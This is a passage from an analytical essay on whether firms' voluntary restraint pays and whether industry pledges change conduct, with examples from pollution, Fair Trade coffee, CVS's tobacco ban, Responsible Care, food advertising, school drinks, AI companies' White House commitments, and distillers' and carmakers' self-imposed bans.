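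Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss was about nine times the fines and about five times the fines and compensation together. The paper's conclusion gives "nine times" for the two together, which doesn't match its figures.

The third-party average comes from only 14 cases, so the true figure could be a loss of 1% or more. The evidence for a difference between the two groups is stronger, and the difference remained when the economists put back cases they had excluded.

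They also checked whether investors were only reacting to the end of a profitable practice. If so, shares should have fallen further after misconduct that clearly raised profit, such as misleading advertisements, than after carelessness with customers' confidential information. They found no such difference, although 26 cases are too few to rule one out.

Armour and colleagues mention a study by Haslem, Hutton and Smith that found smaller losses across a large sample of corporate lawsuits, perhaps because the sample included milder cases.

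### Polluters pay the fine and little else

Pollution mostly harms people who have no dealings with the polluter. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies lost market value when they broke environmental laws, but only about as much as the legal penalties cost them. The study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, although the economists knew the fines for only 148, according to a summary of the same title by the investment firm Mirova.

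Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis on the original data and got the same result. In newer cases, they found that share prices fell by less than in the original ones, and again there was no significant reputational penalty on average. Legal penalties had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the companies' value.

Investors may already have expected some companies to pollute. An oil refiner's poor record might have lowered its share price for years, and a study of reactions to its latest violation would miss that effect.

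### Why strangers get less protection

Customers have a selfish reason to react when a firm cheats other customers, because they could be next. Savers have no such reason to leave a bank that fails to check for money laundering, however much harm the laundered money does.

The British averages show how much a firm's decision can depend on whether it would harm customers or strangers. Suppose a firm worth 1,000 could make 10 by mistreating its customers. If the regulator caught it, the firm would lose about 23 in reputation and pay about 3, a total of 26. It should treat its customers well if it thinks the chance of getting caught is above 38%. If it could instead make the 10 by harming strangers, it would pay about 2 if caught and lose no reputation, so it would gain 8 even if it were certain to be caught.

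Wehrly concludes that legal penalties matter more where reputational penalties are small. In theory, a firm's total expected penalty should equal the harm it does. If a firm does $100 of harm and expects to lose $80 from damage to its reputation, an expected fine of $20 is enough. If it expects no reputational loss, the expected fine has to be $100.

A firm that lawfully harms strangers faces no fine, and these studies suggest that its customers and investors will not punish it much either. Wanting to keep its customers' trust therefore gives it little reason to protect anyone else. It may still hold back because it fears a new law or a boycott, or because its owners care about the harm.

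A photo service that sells its customers' data may lose those customers. Their photos also show friends who have no account to close, so the service has much less reason to protect the friends unless customers object on their behalf.

All the firms in these studies had broken laws or rules, and an official body usually announced the violation. A firm that exploits its customers lawfully may never face such an announcement, so those firms' losses could be a poor guide to what it risks.

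### A label on the coffee bin

Some customers care about strangers. Fair Trade coffee importers agree to pay farmers more than the market price, though no law requires it and it doesn't improve the taste. In surveys, most shoppers claim they would pay extra for such coffee. In a 2006 survey, over three-quarters of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents more per pound.

Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (2015), tested how a Fair Trade label affected purchases in 26 American grocery stores. They used the two best-selling Fair Trade coffees that the stores sold loose from bins. In half the stores they put a Fair Trade label on the bins, and in the other half a label of the same size and colour that gave only the brand name. After four weeks, the stores swapped labels.

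The Fair Trade label raised sales of the two coffees by about 10%. Some of the extra sales replaced sales of other coffees in the same stores. A darker French roast without the label, probably the closest substitute for one of the two, sold 9% less. Total sales of loose coffee rose by only 1.6%, which could have been chance, so the label may have done little for the stores overall.

In a second experiment, both coffees carried a Fair Trade label throughout, and the researchers raised their prices by a dollar a pound in half the stores at a time. A sign told shoppers that the higher price supported Fair Trade.

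| Coffee | Price per pound | Change in pounds sold |
|---|---|---|
| French roast | $11.99 to $12.99 | Up 2% (could be chance) |
| Cheaper blend | $10.99 to $11.99 | Down about 30% |

Going by past price changes, an 8% rise would normally have cut sales of the French roast by about a third. The experiment's estimate was imprecise, and the true change in sales could plausibly have been anything from a 13% fall to an 18% rise, but even a 13% fall would be much smaller than past price changes predict. The comparison isn't perfect, because those past changes were one-week discounts, which can make shoppers look more sensitive to price than they are.

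Buyers of the blend evidently wanted cheap coffee. Many seem to have switched to a Colombian coffee, the only other one still at $10.99.

A store might do reasonably well even from them. Suppose each pound of either coffee costs the store $8, an invented figure. For every 100 pounds it used to sell, its profit would rise from $399 to $509 on the French roast and fall from $299 to $279 on the blend. The farmers' premium was about 20 cents a pound, so a store that charged a dollar more could keep most of the increase. Before the experiment, the chain had charged nothing extra for Fair Trade.

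Shoppers in the experiment were in a very different position from most buyers, which may explain why its result seems to contradict the studies of pollution. A label from an outside certifier told them about the farmers as they chose their coffee, and switching took no effort. Few people who buy a product know whether its manufacturer broke an environmental law last year. Even with labels, Americans spent less than $5 each on Fair Trade goods in 2011.

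### A pharmacy without cigarettes

In September 2014 the American pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling tobacco in all its stores. Its tobacco sales had been about $2 billion a year, according to Fortune (2015), but the lost profit was smaller. If CVS made 10 cents of profit on every dollar of sales, for example, it gave up $200 million a year on the tobacco itself.

The company changed its name to CVS Health at the same time and presented itself as a health-care provider. In the first quarter affected by the ban, pharmacy sales at existing stores rose by 4.8%, when analysts had expected 2.2%, according to Fortune's *CVS Health’s tobacco ban hits retail sales after one month* (2014). But the ban covered only the last few weeks of the quarter, so it can't explain much of that growth. Other store sales did not make up for the lost tobacco sales.

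A year after CVS stopped selling tobacco, the health-care publication AJMC reported that the company's earnings had risen despite the lost revenue. By late 2016, pharmacy revenue was up 4.7%, but mainly because CVS had bought the pharmacies inside Target's stores. Retail Dive reports that sales outside the pharmacy counter fell by 2.9% at existing stores. It also reports that analysts thought dropping tobacco had strengthened CVS as a health-care provider, but that the company had not done enough for its other retail sales.

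These results can't show whether the decision paid, because nobody knows how CVS would have done if it had kept selling cigarettes. CVS also changed its name, bought a rival's pharmacies and altered its discounts. Comparing it with Walgreens, a rival that kept selling tobacco, doesn't solve the problem. CVS may have dropped tobacco because it had more to gain in health care, in which case Walgreens could have lost money by doing the same. *CVS Claims Smokers Just Quit*, from the convenience stores' trade association, NACS, notes that other drugstore chains did not follow, though they would have had good reason to if CVS had obviously profited.

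In *What Happens When a Retailer Drops a Product Category?* (2021), Ali Goli and Pradeep Chintagunta compared sales before and after a national pharmacy chain, almost certainly CVS, dropped tobacco. They also studied places where the law made pharmacies stop selling it. Sales of other products fell by about 4%, according to INFORMS's *Banning Unhealthy Products in Plea for Public Health Has Financial Downfalls* (2021). The Foster School of Business's *Unhealthy Sales* gives the likely reason: people who come in for cigarettes also buy items like milk or batteries, and when they have to buy their cigarettes elsewhere, they buy those items there too.

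Some nonsmokers seem to have liked the change, since Chicago Booth, Chintagunta's business school, describes an increase in nonsmoking households. But they did not spend enough to make up for the sales lost from smokers, at least in the short term. Pharmacies that had no choice about giving up tobacco also lost sales. If shoppers had strongly rewarded the chain for choosing to do so, its other sales should have held up better than theirs.

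The finding counts against the idea that restraint quickly pays for itself through store sales, but it doesn't cover everything CVS might have gained. If an insurer or a hospital preferred to work with a pharmacy that didn't sell cigarettes, the benefit would not appear in sales of goods such as milk.

It is also unclear how much CVS's sacrifice helped smokers. CVS's own researchers reported that cigarette purchases fell after the company stopped selling them, but Chicago Booth found little evidence that such decisions change smokers' overall behaviour. Cigarette sales at convenience stores grew by 3.4% in 2015, and NACS attributes part of that growth to CVS's withdrawal.

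### When every store has to stop

On 1 January 2021 two Californian cities, Beverly Hills and Manhattan Beach, banned nearly all tobacco sales. *Effect of tobacco sales bans on retail sales* (Mukand, Max and colleagues, 2025) compared stores there with a weighted average of Californian stores whose earlier sales followed a similar path. It found no significant change in sales of other products. It also found that smokers did not cross into neighbouring areas in noticeable numbers, except to buy cigars.

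This suggests that CVS lost sales of other products mainly because smokers could easily go to a competitor that still sold cigarettes. A law that covers only pharmacies leaves smokers the same option, which would explain why Goli and Chintagunta found losses under such laws too. When every store has to stop selling cigarettes, a smoker who wants milk has no reason to avoid the nearest one. Restraint may therefore cost a store much less when its competitors have to do the same.

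The evidence for this is thin. The study had data on only seven stores in the two cities, all belonging to chains, so a modest fall in sales could have gone undetected. Owners of small shops there told other researchers in 2022 that they had lost business to neighbouring cities. Both cities are also wealthier than most of California, and their shops may already have depended less on smokers.

### What would settle the question

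A chain could test part of the claim by dropping tobacco from a randomly chosen half of its stores, then tracking its profit on everything loyalty-card holders bought over several years, including prescriptions. This would show how many smokers it lost and how many local nonsmokers it gained. The test would not measure any goodwill the chain earned nationally, because customers of both groups of stores would have heard the same news.

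To measure that goodwill, researchers would need many firms that began to restrain themselves for reasons unrelated to their prospects, such as an heir unexpectedly inheriting the company and objecting to one of its products. If these firms earned as much over the next ten years as similar firms that carried on as before, the market would have compensated them for their restraint.

The gap between customers and strangers needs a different test. Researchers could look for companies that lawfully harmed their customers in one case and outsiders in another, with similar damage and publicity, and track their sales and share prices. They could also put the information about outsiders on the product, as the coffee experiment did. If sales then fell, customers had mostly been unaware of the harm, and labels could partly replace a law. If sales held up, the outsiders would need some other protection.

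## Whether pledges change what firms do

Customers and investors who want to reward restraint often have little evidence of it beyond a firm's promise, which may consist of signing an industry code. Sceptics argue that a code without penalties appeals most to firms with the most to hide, so membership may be no evidence of restraint, or even a bad sign.

### Why dirty firms join

Economists call this problem adverse selection. An insurer that charges everyone the same price suffers from it, because people who expect to fall ill are the most eager to buy.

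Suppose an industry has 40 dirty firms and 60 clean ones. Protests, lawsuits and inspections cost a dirty firm 10 a year and a clean firm 2. Its trade association writes a code of conduct. Membership costs 1 a year in fees and paperwork, but cuts those other costs by 30% because outsiders give members the benefit of the doubt.

A dirty firm saves 3 by joining, so it joins. A clean firm saves only 0.6, so it stays out unless it has another reason, such as protecting a famous name from damage when the industry looks bad. If ten clean firms join for that reason, 80% of the members are dirty, compared with 40% of the whole industry and none of the firms that stayed out.

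The code can also make a firm's conduct worse, a problem known as moral hazard. Suppose a firm could become clean by spending 7 a year. Without the code it would do so, because its losses from protests and lawsuits would fall from 10 to 2. Membership cuts those losses to 7 if the firm stays dirty and 1.4 if it cleans up, so cleaning up would save a member only 5.6, less than the 7 it costs. The firm does best to join and stay dirty, which costs it 8 a year in total, compared with 9 for cleaning up outside the code.

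An inspector who expelled dirty members would solve both problems. Outsiders would also solve them if they could see how each firm behaved, because they would stop giving dirty members the benefit of the doubt.

### The chemical industry's code

American chemical companies adopted the Responsible Care code in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Jennifer Nash surveyed American trade associations' environmental codes and found such codes only in industries that the public distrusted or thought dangerous.

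Responsible Care included more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. Members had to reduce their waste continually, for example, but each company chose its own target, and using less office paper could count. Companies assessed their own progress every year, and their chief executives signed the results. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

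King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the code worked without penalties for violators. Members might have shamed one another into improving, or learned from one another how to pollute less. They used government figures on toxic releases from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, giving more weight to more poisonous chemicals. They compared each plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry, so that a company would not look dirty merely because it made products that are hard to make cleanly.

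The members were dirtier than non-members by this measure, as adverse selection predicts. They were also larger and better known, which fits the idea that some firms joined to protect a famous name. After 1990 the members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members did. But King and Lenox found no significant effect when they relied only on companies that joined or left during the period. Few companies did either, so this test is weak.

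The whole industry's toxic releases fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large improvement since joining. But non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members kept to their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. They also acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier because they reported their releases more carefully.

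### What would members have done otherwise?

A simple comparison of members with non-members will make the code look worse than it is if firms join because they find pollution hard to reduce, and better than it is if they join because they were about to clean up anyway.

To test whether joining a self-regulation programme changes how much a plant pollutes, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. Suppose local pressure in New Jersey makes Dow Chemical more likely to join. Dow's plant in Louisiana then joins too, but the pressure in New Jersey gives it no other reason to pollute more or less. If plants like the one in Louisiana then pollute differently from similar plants outside the programme, membership is the likely cause. This reasoning fails if Dow develops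 cleaner equipment in New Jersey and installs it in Louisiana.

"Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?" (2013) studied 3,278 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001. It estimated that membership in Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary program, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the program. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so the increase offset more than three years of that decline.

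The size of that effect is uncertain. An earlier version of the work, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee. Its main estimate was a small increase that could have been chance, with a plausible range from a 2% fall to a 12% rise. Neither version supports the claim that the code reduced pollution. The National Science Foundation and the University of Pittsburgh funded the earlier version, so neither the industry nor its critics paid for it.

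The same two economists found a much better result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate dropped to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which still implies savings of $180 million a year.

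The code prevented accidents but did not reduce pollution, so it seems to have worked where members already wanted the result. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, injures its workers and gets into the newspapers, so a manager who learns from another company how to prevent one has good reason to use the advice. Routine emissions mostly harm people who may never find out where they came from.

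### Whether inspectors and expulsions help

Responsible Care has since changed. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the programme's vice president answered the critics by pointing to a new management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification. From 2005, the programme required every member to get outside certification.

In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King cites a government report that credited this research with helping the programme achieve its promise. Later measurements are less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change. It covered 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on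 emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison with 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents.

The most likely reason is that the certifiers were checking management systems. A company can have a manager in charge of pollution, written procedures and an annual review, and still pollute as much as before. Both studies could also have missed a small improvement, particularly in accidents, which are rare.

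Expulsion may do more to keep dirty firms out. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) draws on a 2003 comparison by Lenox and Nash of four American programmes, run by associations of chemical manufacturers, chemical distributors, textile companies, and paper and timber companies. Lenox and Nash compared the pollution of each programme's members with that of non-members in the same industry. Responsible Care had attracted the dirtier firms. The paper and timber association, which had expelled companies for breaking its code, had attracted cleaner ones. This is weak evidence, because there were only four programmes and they differed in many other ways, but the pattern is what the sceptics would predict.

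### A better reputation without less pollution

Responsible Care did benefit the industry. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King measured how much an accident at one chemical company hurt the share prices of others. They used 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone, excluding Bhopal, and tracked each company's abnormal return over the next five days.

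| Period | Average loss to other firms in the same line of business |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal (1980–84) | About 0.3% |
| After Bhopal, before the code (1985–89) | About 1.1% |
| After the code began (1990–2000) | Negligible |

After Bhopal, investors evidently came to see every accident as a threat to the whole industry, as the theory of collective reputation would predict. The threat then disappeared around the time the code began.

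The number of days since the Bhopal disaster did not explain the change, which counts against the idea that memories of it had faded. Barnett and King also found that the improvement came from accidents at member companies becoming less damaging to everyone else. The first public figures on each plant's toxic releases, which also came out in 1989, could have helped investors tell companies apart, but they don't explain this finding.

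Barnett and King think members managed this by talking to people. Members gave thousands of plant tours, met local officials and helped one another respond to emergencies. After touring an Exxon plant, one city manager was less afraid of it, though he still didn't expect the industry to always be safe.

Companies could free-ride on the programme's tours and advertising, because non-members benefited as much as members did. Members' shares fell at least as much as non-members' after an accident at another company, which suggests that investors did not treat membership as a signal of safety.

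An industry whose problem is its reputation can solve that problem by reassuring people, without changing much else. The chemical companies were in this position. Fishermen who agree to protect a fishery, by contrast, fail if the fish disappear, whatever the public thinks of them.

### Food advertisements that children see

Limits on marketing should be easier to check than limits on pollution, because the public can see the advertisements. In November 2006 ten American food and drink companies, including McDonald's, Kellogg and Coca-Cola, joined the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative, run by the business-supported Council of Better Business Bureaus. The companies promised that at least half of their advertising to children under 12 would promote healthier products or healthy living, and later extended the promise to all of their advertising to that age group.

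The council monitors the companies and has regularly reported that nearly all of them comply. But outside researchers found that most of the food advertisements children saw were still for products high in saturated fat, sugar or salt. *Trends in the Nutritional Content of Television Food Advertisements Seen by Children in the United States* (Powell et al., 2011), which combined audience ratings with the nutritional content of each advertised product, reports that the share was 94% in 2003 and 86% in 2009. Children were seeing fewer food advertisements overall, but more for fast food.

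Dale Kunkel and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating Industry Self-Regulation of Food Marketing to Children*, looked only at children's programmes and found no significant improvement in the foods advertised between 2007 and 2013. About 80% of those advertised in 2013 were still in the least healthy of the study's three categories.

Both sides can be right, because companies could keep the promise without changing much. Until the end of 2013, each company wrote its own definition of a healthier product, so a sugary cereal could qualify if its maker set the sugar limit high enough. In a 2013 study of children's programmes, Powell and colleagues found that 98% of the members' advertisements seen by children aged two to five were for products high in fat, sugar or salt, compared with 81% for companies outside the initiative. The gap looks like adverse selection, though the companies that joined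 were also the ones that already sold the most sweets and cereals to children.

The pledge also covered only programmes with a large share of children in the audience, typically 35% or more. Suppose a cartoon has a million viewers, 600,000 of them children, and a talent show has ten million, 2.5 million of them children. The pledge covers the cartoon, where children are 60% of the audience, but not the talent show, where they are 25%, even though an advertisement there reaches about four times as many children. In Powell's 2013 study, fewer than half of the food advertisements that young children saw were on children's programmes.

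The companies fund the initiative that declares them compliant. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity that campaigns against childhood obesity, helped fund Powell's research. Both funders had a view about the answer, but Powell's figures come from audience ratings and product labels that others could check.

### Fewer calories on the way to school

The drinks industry's promise about schools changed much more. In May 2006 Coca-Cola, PepsiCo and Cadbury Schweppes agreed with the Alliance for a Healthier Generation, which Bill Clinton's foundation and the American Heart Association had set up, to stop selling full-calorie soft drinks in American schools by the 2009–10 school year. Primary schools would get only water, milk and juice, while high schools could also have diet and some low-calorie drinks.

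Robert Wescott and colleagues reported in *Industry Self-Regulation to Improve Student Health* (2012) that the calories in drinks shipped to schools fell by 90% between 2004 and the 2009–10 school year. Shipments of full-calorie soft drinks fell by 97%.

The industry's trade association paid for that evaluation, and the companies supplied the figures, but the researchers compared these figures with schools' contracts and with other studies of what schools sold. A company might misstate its figures by a few per cent, but it would struggle to hide soft drinks still in thousands of school vending machines, where any parent could see them.

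It is less certain how much of the fall the agreement caused. The count starts in 2004, two years before the companies signed, and many states and school districts were already restricting soft drinks. Lawyers were also threatening to sue the companies over school sales. There was no comparison group of schools outside the agreement, so nobody can say what would have happened without it.

A fall in shipments to schools doesn't mean that children drank 90% less sugar, because a child who can't buy a cola at school can buy one on the way home, quite possibly from the same company. Daniel Taber and colleagues (2012) compared pupils in 40 states and found that those in states that had banned all sugary drinks from middle schools bought fewer of them at school, but consumed about the same amount in total as pupils in other states.

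That may help explain why the companies kept the promise. They could keep selling water and diet drinks in the same machines, so they gave up only part of their school sales and could hope to recover some of the lost sales outside school.

### Scoring the AI companies' promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence that each company had done what it promised by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%. Every company reported what its models could do, which is also good advertising. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting their models from theft, and the average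 there was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but that is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two-thirds.)

A score of zero may mean only that a company kept its precautions private, which is sometimes sensible for security. High scores can mislead too. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-made images and sound, but many got full marks because they made neither. Wang and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the commitments had changed what companies did, since nobody had recorded what the companies would have done without them.

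Newer assessments use different criteria, so they don't show whether the 53% has risen. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies' published plans for managing catastrophic risks and found many promises too vague for outsiders to judge whether a company had kept them. Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, an organisation that rates such plans. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, says in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that the plans have "weak teeth". It gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+, and concluded that the largest companies had weakened important commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

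### What the stronger codes had

| Code | Measurable target | Outside verification | Penalty | Main loophole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | None for pollution in the original code | Compulsory certification from 2005 | Expulsion, unused in the first decade | Companies chose their own goals |
| Children's food advertising | Yes, but each company set its own until the end of 2013 | By a body that the companies fund | Expulsion and referral to regulators | Programmes for the whole family |
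| School drinks | A list of permitted drinks | By researchers whom the industry paid | No fines | Sales outside school |
| 2023 AI commitments | Very few | None | None | Vague wording |

Penalties can come from outside the industry. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's programme, which began after the accident at Three Mile Island. It covers a small number of companies and is backed by a government regulator. The programme has twice given the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who studied the programme, considered it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

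Of the four pledges, the school drinks agreement shows the clearest change in conduct, although it had no fines and the industry paid its evaluator. Only three large companies had to carry it out, its list of drinks left little room for interpretation, and anyone could check a vending machine. The outside audits promised in the September 2026 accord on AI could achieve as little as Responsible Care's certification did unless the companies first agree on what an auditor should measure.

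## How long restraint lasts under competition

American distillers kept their commercials off television for 48 years. American carmakers promised in 1957 to stop backing races, but they soon resumed in secret and began openly abandoning the promise after five years. Both industries feared the government, so fear alone can't explain why the distillers' promise lasted nearly ten times as long.

### The distillers and their rivals in beer

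Distillers gave up radio advertising in 1936, three years after the end of Prohibition, to placate people who were angry that liquor was legal again. They extended the ban to television in 1948. Brewers and winemakers faced less hostility and saw no need to join them, according to the Cato Institute.

The distillers did well enough for decades under their television ban, although an agreement that leaves out the main competitors ought to be fragile. In 1970, after 22 years of the ban, spirits had 44% of the American alcohol market and beer had 45%. Liquor sales peaked in 1979 at about 200 million cases, then fell to 135 million by 1996. By 1995, spirits' share had fallen to 29%, while beer's had risen to 59%.

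The ban probably caused little of this decline. Americans were turning away from liquor because of health worries and stricter drunk-driving laws. Whiskey accounted for most of the lost sales, while vodka, rum and tequila gained market share under the ban. The distillers still wanted the ban gone because they needed drinkers under 30, whom television and radio reached best, and brewers were spending $626 million a year on television.

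In the autumn of 1995, executives at Seagram, one of the largest distillers, wrote a 27-page memo with a plan to leave the ban. They decided to gradually start advertising on cable and local stations without announcing it. The Los Angeles Times' *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey* reports that the first commercial, for Crown Royal whiskey, ran in March 1996 during a little-watched equestrian event on cable. In June, Seagram showed it on a local station in Corpus Christi, Texas, and President Clinton publicly objected. Seagram counted about 100 calls from consumers, whose opinions were mixed.

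Starting small let Seagram see how everyone would react before it had spent much. It also had a precedent in Domecq Importers, which had advertised a brandy on Spanish-language television for years with little fuss.

The usual threat of advertising in return did not deter Seagram. The other distillers wanted to advertise anyway, and Seagram didn't mind if they did, because they all hoped to win customers from beer. The makers of Jack Daniel's and Smirnoff soon said they were inclined to end the ban, and a spokesman for one of them asked for "a level playing field".

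The threat of a law had also weakened. In May 1996 the Supreme Court ruled against Rhode Island's ban on advertising liquor prices, which made it harder for any government to restrict truthful advertisements. Seagram had already written its memo and shown its first commercial, so the ruling can't have prompted it to break the industry's voluntary ban, but it may well have reassured other firms. On 7 November the trade association's policy board, whose eight members represented about 90% of the spirits sold in the country, voted unanimously to end the voluntary ban.

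### The networks that still said no

Liquor commercials stayed off national television after the vote. ABC, CBS and Fox announced that they would refuse them, and NBC advised its stations to do the same. According to the Cato Institute's account, the networks did this because they feared that a public outcry over liquor could lead to rules that would cost them their beer advertising revenue.

The big networks were also waiting to hear whether the FCC, which licenses broadcasters, would charge them for new digital channels, which might have cost as much as $10 billion. Robert Johnson, whose cable network accepted liquor ads, thought the others were afraid of annoying the FCC's chairman. The FCC gave them the channels free in April 1997. The Los Angeles Times' *Seagram to Continue TV-Radio Advertising* reports that the big networks were still refusing liquor ads after that, when Seagram's had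 already run in 51 local television markets. The channels were therefore at most part of the reason they refused.

NBC changed its mind in December 2001 and agreed to run liquor ads from Diageo, the British company that by then owned Smirnoff. The ads would run late in the evening. For the first four months Diageo would show only messages against alcohol abuse, and after that every fifth ad would carry one. *NBC ditches plan to run liquor commercials* (2002), from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, reports that the commerce committees of both houses of Congress asked NBC to reconsider or explain itself at hearings. NBC gave up the plan in March 2002, before showing any ordinary liquor commercials.

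Congress had passed no law, and the distillers had kept advertising through years of similar threats. NBC had more to lose than the distillers, because restrictions on all alcohol advertising would have cost it the brewers' money. Some analysts thought the distillers would gain from such restrictions, since brewers advertised far more.

Pre-emption explains why the distillers started the ban and why the networks continued it, while the wish to soften competition explains much less. Distillers kept competing with one another through expensive print campaigns, and by the 1990s they wanted to compete more with beer.

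### Racing in secret

Carmakers in the 1950s paid for racing teams because victories sold cars. In 1955 a car flew into the crowd at the Le Mans race in France and killed more than 80 people. By early 1957, Congress was investigating car safety.

General Motors (GM) first considered restraint on its own. In February 1957 it was rumored to be dropping speed from its advertising once its current Chevrolet campaign ended. But its Pontiac division then did well at the Daytona Beach races, and GM relaxed the plan within days, according to Sports Illustrated's *Daytona's Speed Carnival* (1957). That same month GM's president, Harlow Curtice, suggested that the whole industry play down performance, according to *GM's Infamous Racing Ban of 1963* on PontiacV8, a specialist blog that draws on newspapers of the time.

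On 6 June the Automobile Manufacturers Association voted to take its members out of racing and to emphasise safety in their advertising. Time reported that the vote was unanimous and that the carmakers were tired of the "expensive speed sweepstakes". Sports Illustrated's *Scorecard* (1962) said they had been "fearful of Congress". Both motives are plausible, because rivals' racing budgets largely cancel out, as advertising budgets do, so the companies could save money and calm Congress with the same promise.

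At first the carmakers kept their agreement to stay out of racing. SPEED SPORT's *NASCAR In 1957* (2023), which reprints reports from the time, quotes a member of the Chevrolet team who was going home to California to look for a job. John Holman of the Ford team was closing his shop. But by 1962 insiders knew that Holman and a partner had long been running an unofficial Ford team.

The companies got round the agreement by selling racing drivers parts listed as "optional equipment" and by quietly helping favoured private teams. In 1961 Ford bought Autolite, a maker of spark plugs that had a $2 million racing programme. Henry Ford II, who was Ford's chairman and from that June also president of the association that had made the agreement, argued that it didn't apply to a parts supplier whose contracts were older than the purchase.

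A rival could see a Pontiac win a race but could not easily prove who had paid for its engine. By April 1962, Congressman Paul Rogers was complaining that the carmakers were breaking their word.

Ford withdrew from the agreement in June 1962. In a statement quoted in SPEED SPORT's *NASCAR In 1962* (2023), Henry Ford II said that companies had followed it for a while, but some divisions, "including our own, interpreted the resolution more and more freely". He thought it no longer had any purpose or effect. Chrysler withdrew straight after.

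The statement was candid, but it was also convenient for Ford. Pontiac and Chevrolet were winning most of the races, and a company losing a secret contest has the most to gain from competing openly. Ford executives later told the magazine that the company had started returning to racing in 1960. Sports Illustrated's *Someone Up There Said 'Let's Race,' and Lo Ford Came Flying* (1967) describes Henry Ford II as "weary of being beaten not racing by people who also were not racing".

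Secret breaches make an agreement less worth keeping. Suppose two carmakers each earn 10 a year if neither races and 6 if both race openly. If both race in secret while the agreement stands, each spends 3 and gains no advantage over the other, so each earns 7. The collapse of the agreement would then cost each company only 1 a year instead of 4.

### What became of those that kept the promise

American Motors, the smallest of the four main companies, seems to have kept its word. It advertised that the only race its Rambler cared about was the human race. Jalopnik's *How The 1957 Racing Ban Killed American Factory Race Teams Overnight* claims that American Motors' sales fell because nobody saw its cars on the track, but PontiacV8 describes 1963 as a very good year for the company. Both sources are motoring journalism, and neither separates the effect of racing from other influences on sales.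 People who bought the economical Rambler probably did not choose it based on racing results.

In January 1963 Roy Abernethy, the head of American Motors, warned in a speech that his competitors' speed advertising would attract the government's attention. PontiacV8 reports that GM's executives met within hours and ordered their divisions to stop all racing programmes. Pontiac cancelled its racing engines on 24 January. One of its engineers remembered being told that anyone who broke the rule would be fired.

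GM began enforcing the promise seriously only after two of its rivals had abandoned it. It could still gain by holding back even if no rival did, because it sold more cars than all its competitors combined and would have borne more than half the cost of any law that hit every carmaker in proportion to sales. The Justice Department had also been investigating it for antitrust violations. Nobody has established which worry mattered more, but both suggest that GM was trying to pre-empt government action.

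GM's engineers turned to building fast cars for ordinary roads, starting with the Pontiac GTO. This was a poor result for anyone who had supported the racing ban to make roads safer. Jalopnik also reports that GM kept a few secret racing deals, and that both GM and American Motors had returned to racing in earnest by the end of the decade.

Ford's drivers won 11 of the 16 longer stock-car races in 1963, according to SPEED SPORT's *NASCAR In 1963*. Ford also sold 417,000 Mustangs in the model's first year, which its executives partly credited to what they had learned from racing. Whether racing paid is less clear, since GM still outsold Ford in 1967 without an official racing team.

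### Japan's 276 horsepower

Japanese carmakers called this kind of agreement *jishu-kisei*, or "mutual self-restraint". In the mid-1970s, when street gangs were racing on public roads, the carmakers' trade association suggested limiting every new car sold in Japan to 180 km/h (112 mph), according to The Japan Times' *Why Japan finally got its foot off the brake* (2008).

The association intervened again after road deaths passed 10,000 in 1988. From 1989 Japanese companies advertised no car in Japan with more than 280 metric horsepower (276 in American units). Because the agreement was informal, most of what follows comes from motoring journalists and enthusiasts. According to a 2004 Car and Driver report quoted in The Autopian's *Electric Family Cars Are Becoming Too Powerful*, the cap was meant to avoid a horsepower war in a country with a top speed limit of 62 mph, and the companies had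 endorsed it "at least on paper".

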